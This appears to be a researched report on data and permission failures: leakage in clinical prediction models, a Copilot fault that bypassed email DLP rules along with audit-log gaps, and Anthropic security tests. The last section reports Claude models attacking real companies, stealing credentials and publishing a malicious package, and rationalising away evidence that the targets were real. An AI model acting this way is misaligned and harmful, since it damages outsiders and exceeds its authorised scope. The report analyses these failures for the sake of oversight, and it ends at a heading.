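Diagnosis codes are the crudest example, because hospitals finalise them after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models for predicting outcomes of a hospital stay used codes from that same stay. They also trained their own models to predict hospital deaths from such codes. The models were highly accurate, but among the most important codes were those for brain death and palliative care. Doctors already know that a patient with a code for brain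 death is likely to die.

Researchers also make subtler versions of this mistake. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an error that the researchers found while checking their own earlier model of deaths in intensive care. The model's inputs included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The researchers removed that input and replaced all their earlier results. *ClinSeekAgent* describes a test question that asks a model for a patient's diagnosis but includes the discharge summary, which gives the diagnosis as a Crohn's flare. The test selected the summary by the time it referred to, but staff stored it after the moment of the prediction.

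The effect on accuracy varies. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test in which models list diagnoses for emergency patients at the point of admission, compared the two kinds of query. Switching to availability times removed 2.7% of laboratory results and 19.3% of radiology reports, and changed the model's answers for 11.7% of patients. The F1 score, which combines the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses it finds, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. In *TWICE* (2026), a project to simulate intensive care patients, dating notes by when staff filed them made almost no difference to a simple comparison model. But the inputs recorded only the type of each note, not its text, so there was little to leak. The gain from late data depends on what the data contains, so a developer can't assume it is small without testing.

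### A year of live predictions at Michigan Medicine

The studies above compare two ways of querying stored data. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a model live to predict which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes serious gut infections.

The researchers trained the model on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, using the hospital's research database. They could not run it from that database because new entries took between a day and a week to reach it. So they built a second pipeline that drew medications, vital signs and locations from the live record with a delay of less than eight hours. The new pipeline still took part of the patients' histories from the older one.

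From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored patients every day. These scores covered 26,864 hospital stays, and the patient caught the infection in 188 of them. Only the researchers saw the scores, so the predictions could not affect treatment. The researchers compared the results with those for 25,341 stays in the previous year, for which the model had used the research database.

They used two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets the infection than to one who does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient got the infection, 0 if not), so lower is better. They used it to measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks match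 actual rates.

Both the pipeline and the patients had changed between the years. To separate the two effects, Ötles and colleagues waited until the research database contained the 2020–21 stays, then extracted them from it as well. This gave them two versions of the data for the same patients on the same days.

| | 2019–20, research data | 2020–21, research data | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
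| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The first two columns show the effect of time, because they use the same pipeline in different years, and the last two show the effect of the pipeline, because they use the same year. The AUROC rose by 0.005 with the change of year and fell by 0.016 with the change of pipeline, for an overall loss of 0.011. The Brier score worsened by 0.023 with the change of year and by only 0.003 with the change of pipeline.

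The paper's abstract attributes the drop in performance mainly to the pipeline, but that holds only for ranking patients. The drop in ranking was also small enough to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall AUROC loss ran from −0.033 to 0.056. Calibration clearly got worse, and most of that came with the change of year, when the pandemic had rearranged wards and admissions. (The Brier scores were poor in both years. Giving every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have scored about 0.007. The researchers used each patient's highest daily score, which pushes the estimates up.)

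The firmer finding is that the two pipelines delivered different data about the same patients. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. In 46 stays, the two risk scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these stays included many days when the live pipeline failed to run.

Ötles and colleagues then replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research version, using data from the first half of the year. Replacing the laboratory results did not help (the AUROC went from 0.769 to 0.768), although late results are the standard concern with live data. The largest gain, to 0.787, came from replacing the records of medication during earlier hospital stays. One would expect those records to be settled, but the two versions could differ because the live system had to fill the most recent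 part of the history from a different source, and because staff could later change the codes that determined which earlier visits counted as hospital stays.

Some of the differences were engineering faults. Both pipelines received the same codes for a patient's location but processed them differently, which the hospital could fix by using the same software for both. Other differences came from how hospitals work. Doctors cancel or change medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The researchers switched from medications ordered to medications given, which become known later but change less. They also called for databases that can show their contents at any past moment. They had no such database, and could compare the inputs only because they had kept what the live pipeline delivered.

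### The Epic sepsis model and the doctors' suspicions

A model can also receive the right data at the right time and still give doctors little information they don't already have. The best-studied case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells the software many American hospitals use to keep patient records, released the first version of the model in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

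Early outside tests of Epic's sepsis prediction model were discouraging. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic's fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert setting the researchers used, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

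Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic responded with two points. It said that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold without the tuning a hospital would normally do, and that the model would likely have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The first point doesn't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. The second is fair, but at that threshold the hospital would have had to check close to 40 patients for each of the 183.

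Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he called "imprecise". Billing codes also don't record the hour of onset, and the value of an early warning depends on that hour.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model's warnings came before doctors had acted. They examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (a test for bacteria in the blood) or lactate measurements as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came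 before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, and moved that cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

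On the last row, the model did no better than guessing.

When a model uses doctors' orders as inputs, its score can reflect what a doctor already suspects. Suppose a doctor thinks a feverish patient may have sepsis and prescribes antibiotics. If the model takes antibiotics as an input, the prescription raises the patient's next score, and the alert goes to the doctor whose own judgement helped to cause it. During training, antibiotics look like an excellent predictor because patients who receive them often do turn out to have sepsis. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the starker example of a model that predicts death when staff disconnect a ventilator, and so detects the family's earlier decision to withdraw care.

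The query from the worked example wouldn't catch this, because the prescription was in the file when the model ran. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore treats it as a separate problem from late data. Developers can check for late data by freezing what was visible at prediction time, but clinicians' judgement remains in the inputs even when every time stamp is valid.

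The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has other possible causes, however. Early in a stay there is less data, and the illness may be less apparent. At the first suspicious order, the typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, so it could not draw on the doctors' decisions. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that more than half of Epic's drop came from the harder task and the rest from reliance on orders. The scoring method may also have contributed, because a longer stay gives a patient more chances of a high score, and patients without sepsis could be scored until discharge.

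Becker's Hospital Review asked Epic about the 2024 study for its article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A spokesperson pointed to hospitals that had used the same model in their daily work, citing a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Those results are compatible with the Michigan findings, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion can still get a drug to the patient faster, especially if the hospital assigns staff to respond to it. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics, so the benefit may come as much from how a hospital organises its response as from the prediction.

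### The second version in live use

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, using scores produced in live operation. Both versions ran on the same patients, but only the new one triggered alerts.

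The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the new model does more than reflect what doctors have already ordered. In the cases it caught, it typically flagged the patient 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the system.

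That comparison matters because patients meet the formal definition of sepsis late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians reviewed real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the definition, so a model that predicts sepsis several hours before that point can still alert after a doctor would have recommended treatment.

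Late blood results also affect the new model's scores in the first hour. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if no blood count has come back, because they vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases, with the highest share at the University of Michigan. The reported accuracy does not include them, and in practice they get no usable warning before sepsis begins.

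False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

In a live test, unlike in research data, an alert may also affect the outcome used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and the old model had already been raising alerts, so the effect is probably limited.

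Epic now cites this study when critics raise the earlier ones. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review by Northwell Health researchers that pooled outside tests of Epic's models and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis. Epic replied that most of those tests concerned first-generation models. That is a reasonable defence of the current product, but it doesn't apply to hospitals that have not switched. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

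## Microsoft 365 Copilot: confidential emails and missing log entries

Unlike the hospital models, which often lacked data their developers had counted on, an office assistant is more likely to have too much, because it can search nearly everything its user has permission to open. Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office programs. In early 2026, a fault let it summarise confidential emails that customers had put off limits to it. Customers would have checked Copilot's audit log to find out which emails it had read, but outside researchers had shown a few months earlier that the log could be incomplete.

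### What Copilot can read

Copilot Chat answers requests by retrieving passages from the organisation's emails, documents and chats, using the user's own permissions. According to Microsoft, it shows users content only from items they already have permission to open, so an employee who cannot open the payroll folder cannot reach it through Copilot.

Within that limit, Copilot can reach a very wide range of files, because people share files with whole departments and forget about them. Organisations can narrow that range with sensitivity labels, marks such as "Confidential" that a person or a program attaches to a file or an email. A label may also encrypt the item and give people separate rights to open it (VIEW) and to copy text from it (EXTRACT). In general, Copilot won't summarise an encrypted item for a user who lacks EXTRACT.

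A label without encryption does not stop Copilot from processing an item's content. To block it, an administrator has to write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that names certain labels and excludes the content of any item carrying them. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without such a rule, Copilot processes every document the user can access, "regardless of classification". Even when a policy excludes an item's content, Copilot may still show a link to the item, which the user can open as usual.

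Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of a rule that was working. The writer sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential, and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

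In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders even when their policies excluded those emails. The problem does not appear to have affected other folders.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and gave the cause as a "code issue". A log of Microsoft's alerts seen by The Stack, a technology news site, shows that the company identified this cause and started deploying a repair within three hours of logging the problem. The 13 days between the first customer reports and the advisory are harder to explain. On 10 February, Microsoft reported that the repair was rolling out. On 19 February, it was still waiting for the repair to reach some systems and expected to finish by its next update on 24 February.

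The start date of the exposure is also uncertain. Microsoft marked the issue as ongoing since 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether an update broke the rule that day or whether the first complaints arrived then. If 21 January was the date of the first complaints, the fault began earlier.

Few people noticed the advisory until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. The Stack suggests the wording was partly to blame, because Microsoft's first alert described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator could easily take that to mean the summaries were poor. Even the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros, whose organisation was on the affected list, learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

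Microsoft's explanation, a "code issue", rules out few possible causes. An Office 365 for IT Pros article said a post-incident report should explain whether the flaw had always existed or came from a later change. It also said the Sent Items folder was easy to test because confidential emails routinely end up there. Fox News reported that Microsoft did not reveal how many organisations the fault affected, although customers pay for about 15 million Copilot seats. Microsoft also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left an organisation or crossed an internal boundary.

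### A user's permission and an assistant's permission

In a statement to ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*), Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see," but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

Both claims can be true, because an organisation sets one permission for what a user may open and another, which can be narrower, for what the assistant may read on that user's behalf. A customer with a DLP rule had allowed an employee to read her own confidential emails but had forbidden Copilot to process them. The fault left her permission unchanged and widened Copilot's to match it. Microsoft's reassurance is therefore relevant to the fear that one employee could read another's mail, but customers had written the rule to stop Copilot from processing confidential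 emails.

It was also much clearer which data Copilot was meant to use than in the refund example, where the retailer and its vendor could argue over the meaning of "policy documents". Microsoft's customers had written their intention as a rule that software could apply. Microsoft added that its "data protection policies remained intact", which seems true only in the sense that the rules were still in the settings.

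An organisation can have good reasons to bar an assistant from material its user is allowed to read. According to Microsoft's guidance, an attacker who takes over an employee's account can use Copilot to search everything that account can open far faster than by hand, and a DLP rule keeps the most sensitive items out of that search. Summaries also make it easier to share confidential text by accident. Someone who opens a confidential email sees its label, but someone who asks Copilot a general question may get a sentence from that email among several harmless ones and paste the whole answer into a report. Copilot reduces this risk by displaying labels and copying the strictest one to new documents it creates, though Microsoft lists cases where this does not work, including text from labelled Teams chats.

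Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a shared Teams channel, where other members can read the answers, but it checks only the permissions of the person asking. It can therefore summarise a document that other members aren't allowed to open. Microsoft warns the person asking about this, and administrators can turn the agent off, but they could not use a DLP rule to block its access to labelled files. A statement that the user was authorised to see the material therefore doesn't establish that everyone who saw it was authorised.

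Microsoft has since scheduled a June 2026 preview of another control that separates what Copilot may read from what the employee may read. It keeps emails from external or untrusted domains out of Copilot. Employees need to read mail from outsiders, but an assistant that reads it may also take in hidden instructions, as in the EchoLeak flaw. The case for giving the assistant narrower permission is therefore strong even when nothing in the email is secret.

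Microsoft's point does limit the likely harm. The affected emails were ones the user had written, and Office 365 for IT Pros says that exposing drafts to their own author is arguably less serious, but adds that "a policy is a policy". *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report that a notice about the fault had appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England. NHS England said that any emails Copilot processed had remained accessible only to their authors and that the fault had not exposed patient data.

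Emails written by the user may still have contained other people's messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads in these folders, which is plausible because a reply usually quotes the email it answers. None of these reports identifies a case in which confidential text reached an unauthorised person, but such a case would be hard to identify without fuller disclosure from Microsoft.

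### Where the labels applied

Microsoft's documentation does not seem to have excluded Sent Items and Drafts from the rule. Such an exclusion might have given Microsoft a defence. Most customers had had the safeguard for email for only about five months when the fault removed it. Microsoft (2025) announced in June 2025 that DLP rules for Copilot, which until then had covered only documents, would extend to labelled emails, with general release in August.

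The safeguard was also patchy by design. Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, two months after the fault, sets out the coverage.

| Material | Could a DLP rule based on labels exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Labelled email sent on or after 1 January 2025 | Yes |
| Older labelled email | No |
| Calendar invitations | No |
| Labelled files in SharePoint Online or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage | Yes |
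| Labelled files stored elsewhere | No |
| Files that a user uploads with a request | No |

The first row, read literally, does not cover drafts, because nobody has sent them. But Microsoft did not rely on that reading, since its advisory and its statement both treated labelled drafts as content that Copilot should have left out. Microsoft has also been closing some gaps. Its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced that the policies would extend to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, with a rollout planned from April 2026.

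Encryption would not have provided a second barrier in these two folders. The person who encrypts an item always keeps the EXTRACT right, so Microsoft warns in its documentation that Copilot can always return the content to that person. The DLP rule was therefore the only barrier for emails that users had labelled and encrypted themselves.

The effect of a label such as "Confidential" could also depend on the program. A separate setting stops Office programs from sending a labelled file's content to Copilot. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* quotes Microsoft's warning that such content "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", such as Teams and chat in a browser.

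Customers can test their own settings, but the results are easy to misread. In Practical 365's test, Copilot at first failed to find the labelled documents because the search index did not yet include the new files. The writer thought the setting had blocked them, but Copilot found them later. Changes to a DLP rule can also take up to four hours to take effect. These delays matter when interpreting *Copilot and DLP policy behaviours* (manojviduranga, 2026), an administrator's forum post from June 2026, which reports that snippets of protected files still seemed to appear in Copilot's answers. Nobody had replied to confirm this.

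### The audit log and the gap of 2025

A customer could search the audit log to find out what Copilot had read during the fault. According to Microsoft, the entry for each exchange lists every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed, its sensitivity label's identifier, whether the access succeeded, and details of any policy that blocked it. In principle, an administrator could search entries from 21 January onwards for emails labelled Confidential that Copilot had read. The log does not contain the user's request or Copilot's answer, but Microsoft keeps those elsewhere, and customers can retrieve them with the tools they use to collect evidence for lawsuits.

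Such a search can find only what was logged. Microsoft had released the DLP rule without the audit records that would show it working, and told customers that these would come later (Microsoft, 2024). The 2025 preview for emails again came without alerts or audit records.

The audit records that Microsoft did provide had a more serious defect. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without a matching entry in the log. He discovered this by accident while testing a product that relied on those entries. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he reports that the omission could occur by chance and that a user could also cause it deliberately. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem to Microsoft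 a year earlier.

Microsoft classed the flaw as "important", one step below "critical", and finished fixing it on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a later independent test in which the log listed the files Copilot had consulted.

Korman writes that Microsoft told him on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier security staff use to track known flaws. Its reason, as he quotes it, was that customers did not need to do anything, because Microsoft would install the repair for them. But the repair only made the log accurate from then on. The older entries are still missing, so a customer who had relied on the log in a disciplinary case or a privacy audit would have needed to reopen the question.

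Korman concludes that the log of any organisation using Copilot before 18 August 2025 is "probably wrong". This may be too strong, because he does not say how often entries went missing and his company sells monitoring products. His underlying complaint does not depend on how often it happened, because customers who had not heard of the gap could not check for it.

### Missing entries in Copilot Studio

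Log entries were also missing from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for organisations to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: changing how an agent verifies its users, changing the settings for the agent's own activity log, sharing the agent, and publishing a new version.

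Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four actions produced log entries, but by November two of the actions no longer produced them reliably. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem, while Datadog maintained that it persisted.

These entries concern the permissions and settings in force when an agent acted. Without them, an investigator may know what an agent can reach today but not what it could reach last September, or who could use it then. The missing entries about activity logging are a particular problem because an investigator who finds no recorded conversations for a certain week cannot tell whether nobody used the agent or somebody had switched off the recording.

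### What a customer can no longer establish

When the log is incomplete, as in the refund example, a missing entry does not prove that Copilot did not read a file. Many inquiries depend on such proof. For example, a hospital may need to show that nobody looked at a patient's file, or a company may need to show that a departing employee did not take its price list.

How much missing entries weaken the log as evidence depends on why they are missing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the employee read the price list through Copilot, and then finds no entry. If the log captures every read, the chance falls to zero. If it misses one read in ten at random, the chance falls to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82), which may be good enough. But if the employee would have made sure to leave no entry, finding none is not evidence either way and the chance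 stays at 20%, so a gap that people can exploit weakens the log most in the cases where it matters most.

Other records may fill part of the gap. Microsoft stores Copilot's answers in the user's mailbox, so an investigator could compare an answer with the file it seems to summarise, if the organisation still has the answer and the file has not changed since. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Chat could preserve files that the user had pointed to, but not the version of a file that it had found and returned itself. The audit log also does not capture Copilot's use of Teams meeting transcripts, according to the same documentation, so some entries are missing even when the system works as designed.

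### Why the component that reads the file should write the entry

In the refund example, an investigator could check the agent's log against the store's own. Microsoft's customers could not make such a comparison for files that Copilot read. Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log shows a Copilot interaction instead of the usual entry for a person opening a file. He thinks that is correct, since the person did not open it. But if the Copilot entry leaves out a file, there may be no other entry to reveal the omission.

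The safest place to create the log entry is in the component that fetches the file. That component has the file's identity, version and label, and it runs every time. A language model's output varies with its input, so whether an entry exists should not depend on that output. The fetching component can also save the entry before releasing the text. A logging failure would then leave the user without an answer, and somebody would complain, whereas a missing entry can go unnoticed for a year. Similarly, in Copilot Studio, the component that changes a setting should record the change.

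As with the refund agent, a logged read doesn't prove that the text reached the model, so a good record should also include the model's input. Logging every read produces many more entries, since an assistant may open several files briefly and use only one. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opponents in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot consulted, arguing that any of them might be relevant.

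Entries of this kind could have helped find the fault in Sent Items and Drafts sooner. An entry that shows a Confidential label, a successful read and no policy block means the customer's own rule was broken, and a program can search for such entries every night. The check would fail if the faulty code also supplied the label to the log, so the component that fetches the email would have to take the label from the email itself.

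## AI laboratory tests that were wrongly believed to be offline

Copilot's audit log left out files that the assistant had read. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had detailed transcripts of its models breaking into real organisations' systems, but for months nobody noticed what was in them. The models were taking security tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

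### A false statement in the prompt

To learn what safeguards a new model needs before release, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that occurred across six runs of such tests. All six runs took place in an environment built by Irregular, an outside security company. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

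In every run, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that the machines were online. Claude was meant to see only the contents of the exercise, but it could also reach the public internet.

The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. This would have been harmless on a sealed network, where everything the model could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic was in effect relying on the lack of an internet connection to keep its models away from outsiders, so once there was a connection, the instructions did not rule out a real company as a target.

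A company's login page is normally a sign that the company exists. But to a system that has been falsely told there is no internet, the page suggests a careful imitation, and added realism only suggests a better one. Anthropic points out that test environments often include realistic details, so a convincing target alone would not have been enough for Claude to tell that anything was wrong.

Some kinds of evidence should still count against the prompt's false statement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prompt leaves a reader 999 to 1 confident that everything is simulated. A realistic web page barely changes those odds, because a good simulation would include one too. But if the reader finds something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, perhaps a security certificate that would be hard to fake, the odds fall to about 50 to 1. A second, equally strong and independent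 sign lowers them to 2.5 to 1, and a third makes it 8 to 1 that the internet is real. The false statement can therefore excuse a wrong conclusion early in a run, but not one that stays the same however much contrary evidence the reader finds. Each of these runs involved at least ten hours of work.

### How each model responded to signs of reality

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, accounted for four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. After failing to find the flag in the exercise, the model found and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

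Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then argued itself out of this concern. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' correct date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. Presumably its training had left it expecting an earlier year.

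The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. Its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the test, and the model searched for it elsewhere. It tested at length whether the internet it had found was real, concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and broke into a real company's application. Later it recognised that the company was real and was not part of the exercise, and stopped without being told to.

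In July, Anthropic noted that the newest model had behaved best and called this "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately". It also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and this caution proved justified.

### Anthropic's change of view

Anthropic first judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and an alignment failure would mean that the model was disposed to act in ways its developers did not want. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told something false and had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from it, that they had reached the internet through an open connection without breaking out of anything, and that they had pursued only the task they were given.

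Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. At one point the model had tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Anthropic thought a human participant would have realised from this that it was no longer just an exercise. It also said that the research model should have stopped sooner.

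A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew part of its original account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

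The new assessment relied largely on replays like those Shah tried on artificial cases. Researchers edited what the models had just seen and counted how often the models still took the harmful action.

| Model | Original run | Replays with altered evidence | Replays with an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Called the target real and carried on | A record showing that the company had existed for years: acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without it | A note prohibiting access: 0% |
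| Mythos 5 | Called the target simulated and carried on | Stronger signs of a real system: said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted about as often | A line saying that the host was on the public internet: 0% published the package there |
| Research model | Recognised a real company and stopped | Company name changed to a fictional one: stopped in 0% of replays, compared with 5.5% without the change | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real: stopped in 100% |

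The research model's good conduct was partly luck. When researchers replayed the moment when it had originally stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but Anthropic does not know how likely that was.

The results for Mythos 5 are the most worrying. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified such signs for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but didn't when the evidence appeared in the middle of a task. Stronger evidence affected the model's written output more than its actions.

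Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, about permission. When asked during replays whether it was authorised to enter the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none. When a banner on the target's own page said that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model acted against the target fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were limited to reading. The original data did not state whether the company was in scope.

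The most recent input had an unusually strong effect on the models. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 at once in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context window, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Compaction, which reduces how much of the earlier conversation remains in the model's input, may also have had an effect. After the second compaction, the share of the model's answers acknowledging that it might be harming real systems rose from near zero to about 40%.

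Anthropic also used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words, and these gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The replays also have limits, because edited histories are not perfect copies of the original environment, other AI models graded most of the answers, and a model restarted in the middle of an attack may simply continue it.

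The evidence partly supports both of Anthropic's explanations. The last column of the table is strong evidence that the false statement mattered, because the attack stopped in every case when the model was clearly told that the target was real or off limits. If the prompt had said plainly which systems the models could touch, there might have been no incidents. But the middle column is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake, at least for Mythos 5, because a model that was only misinformed should have become more cautious as evidence of its error grew. As in Tempe, a faulty set-up by one party does not excuse another that was supposed to notice the danger.

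In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic can't tell from these results how many of the runs would have had the same outcome on the real internet.

### Outside review

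Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company under examination. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis, but said in July that it could not yet release more without exposing the affected organisations.

Some outside commentators focused on permissions. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, as saying that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the means should not be surprised by actions "outside our intended scope". His criticism fits a prompt that told the AI to find a flag without specifying any systems to leave alone.

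Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews in which employees may share confidential information. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received broad access to Anthropic's internal systems in October, and METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

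These terms are a real improvement on those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published that month under an earlier arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own document, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. Neither that review nor METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic investigated the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes the November report as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking. METR does not appear to have published findings from that inquiry by early November, so Anthropic's account of why its models acted as they did still lacks independent confirmation.

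### Transcripts that nobody had read

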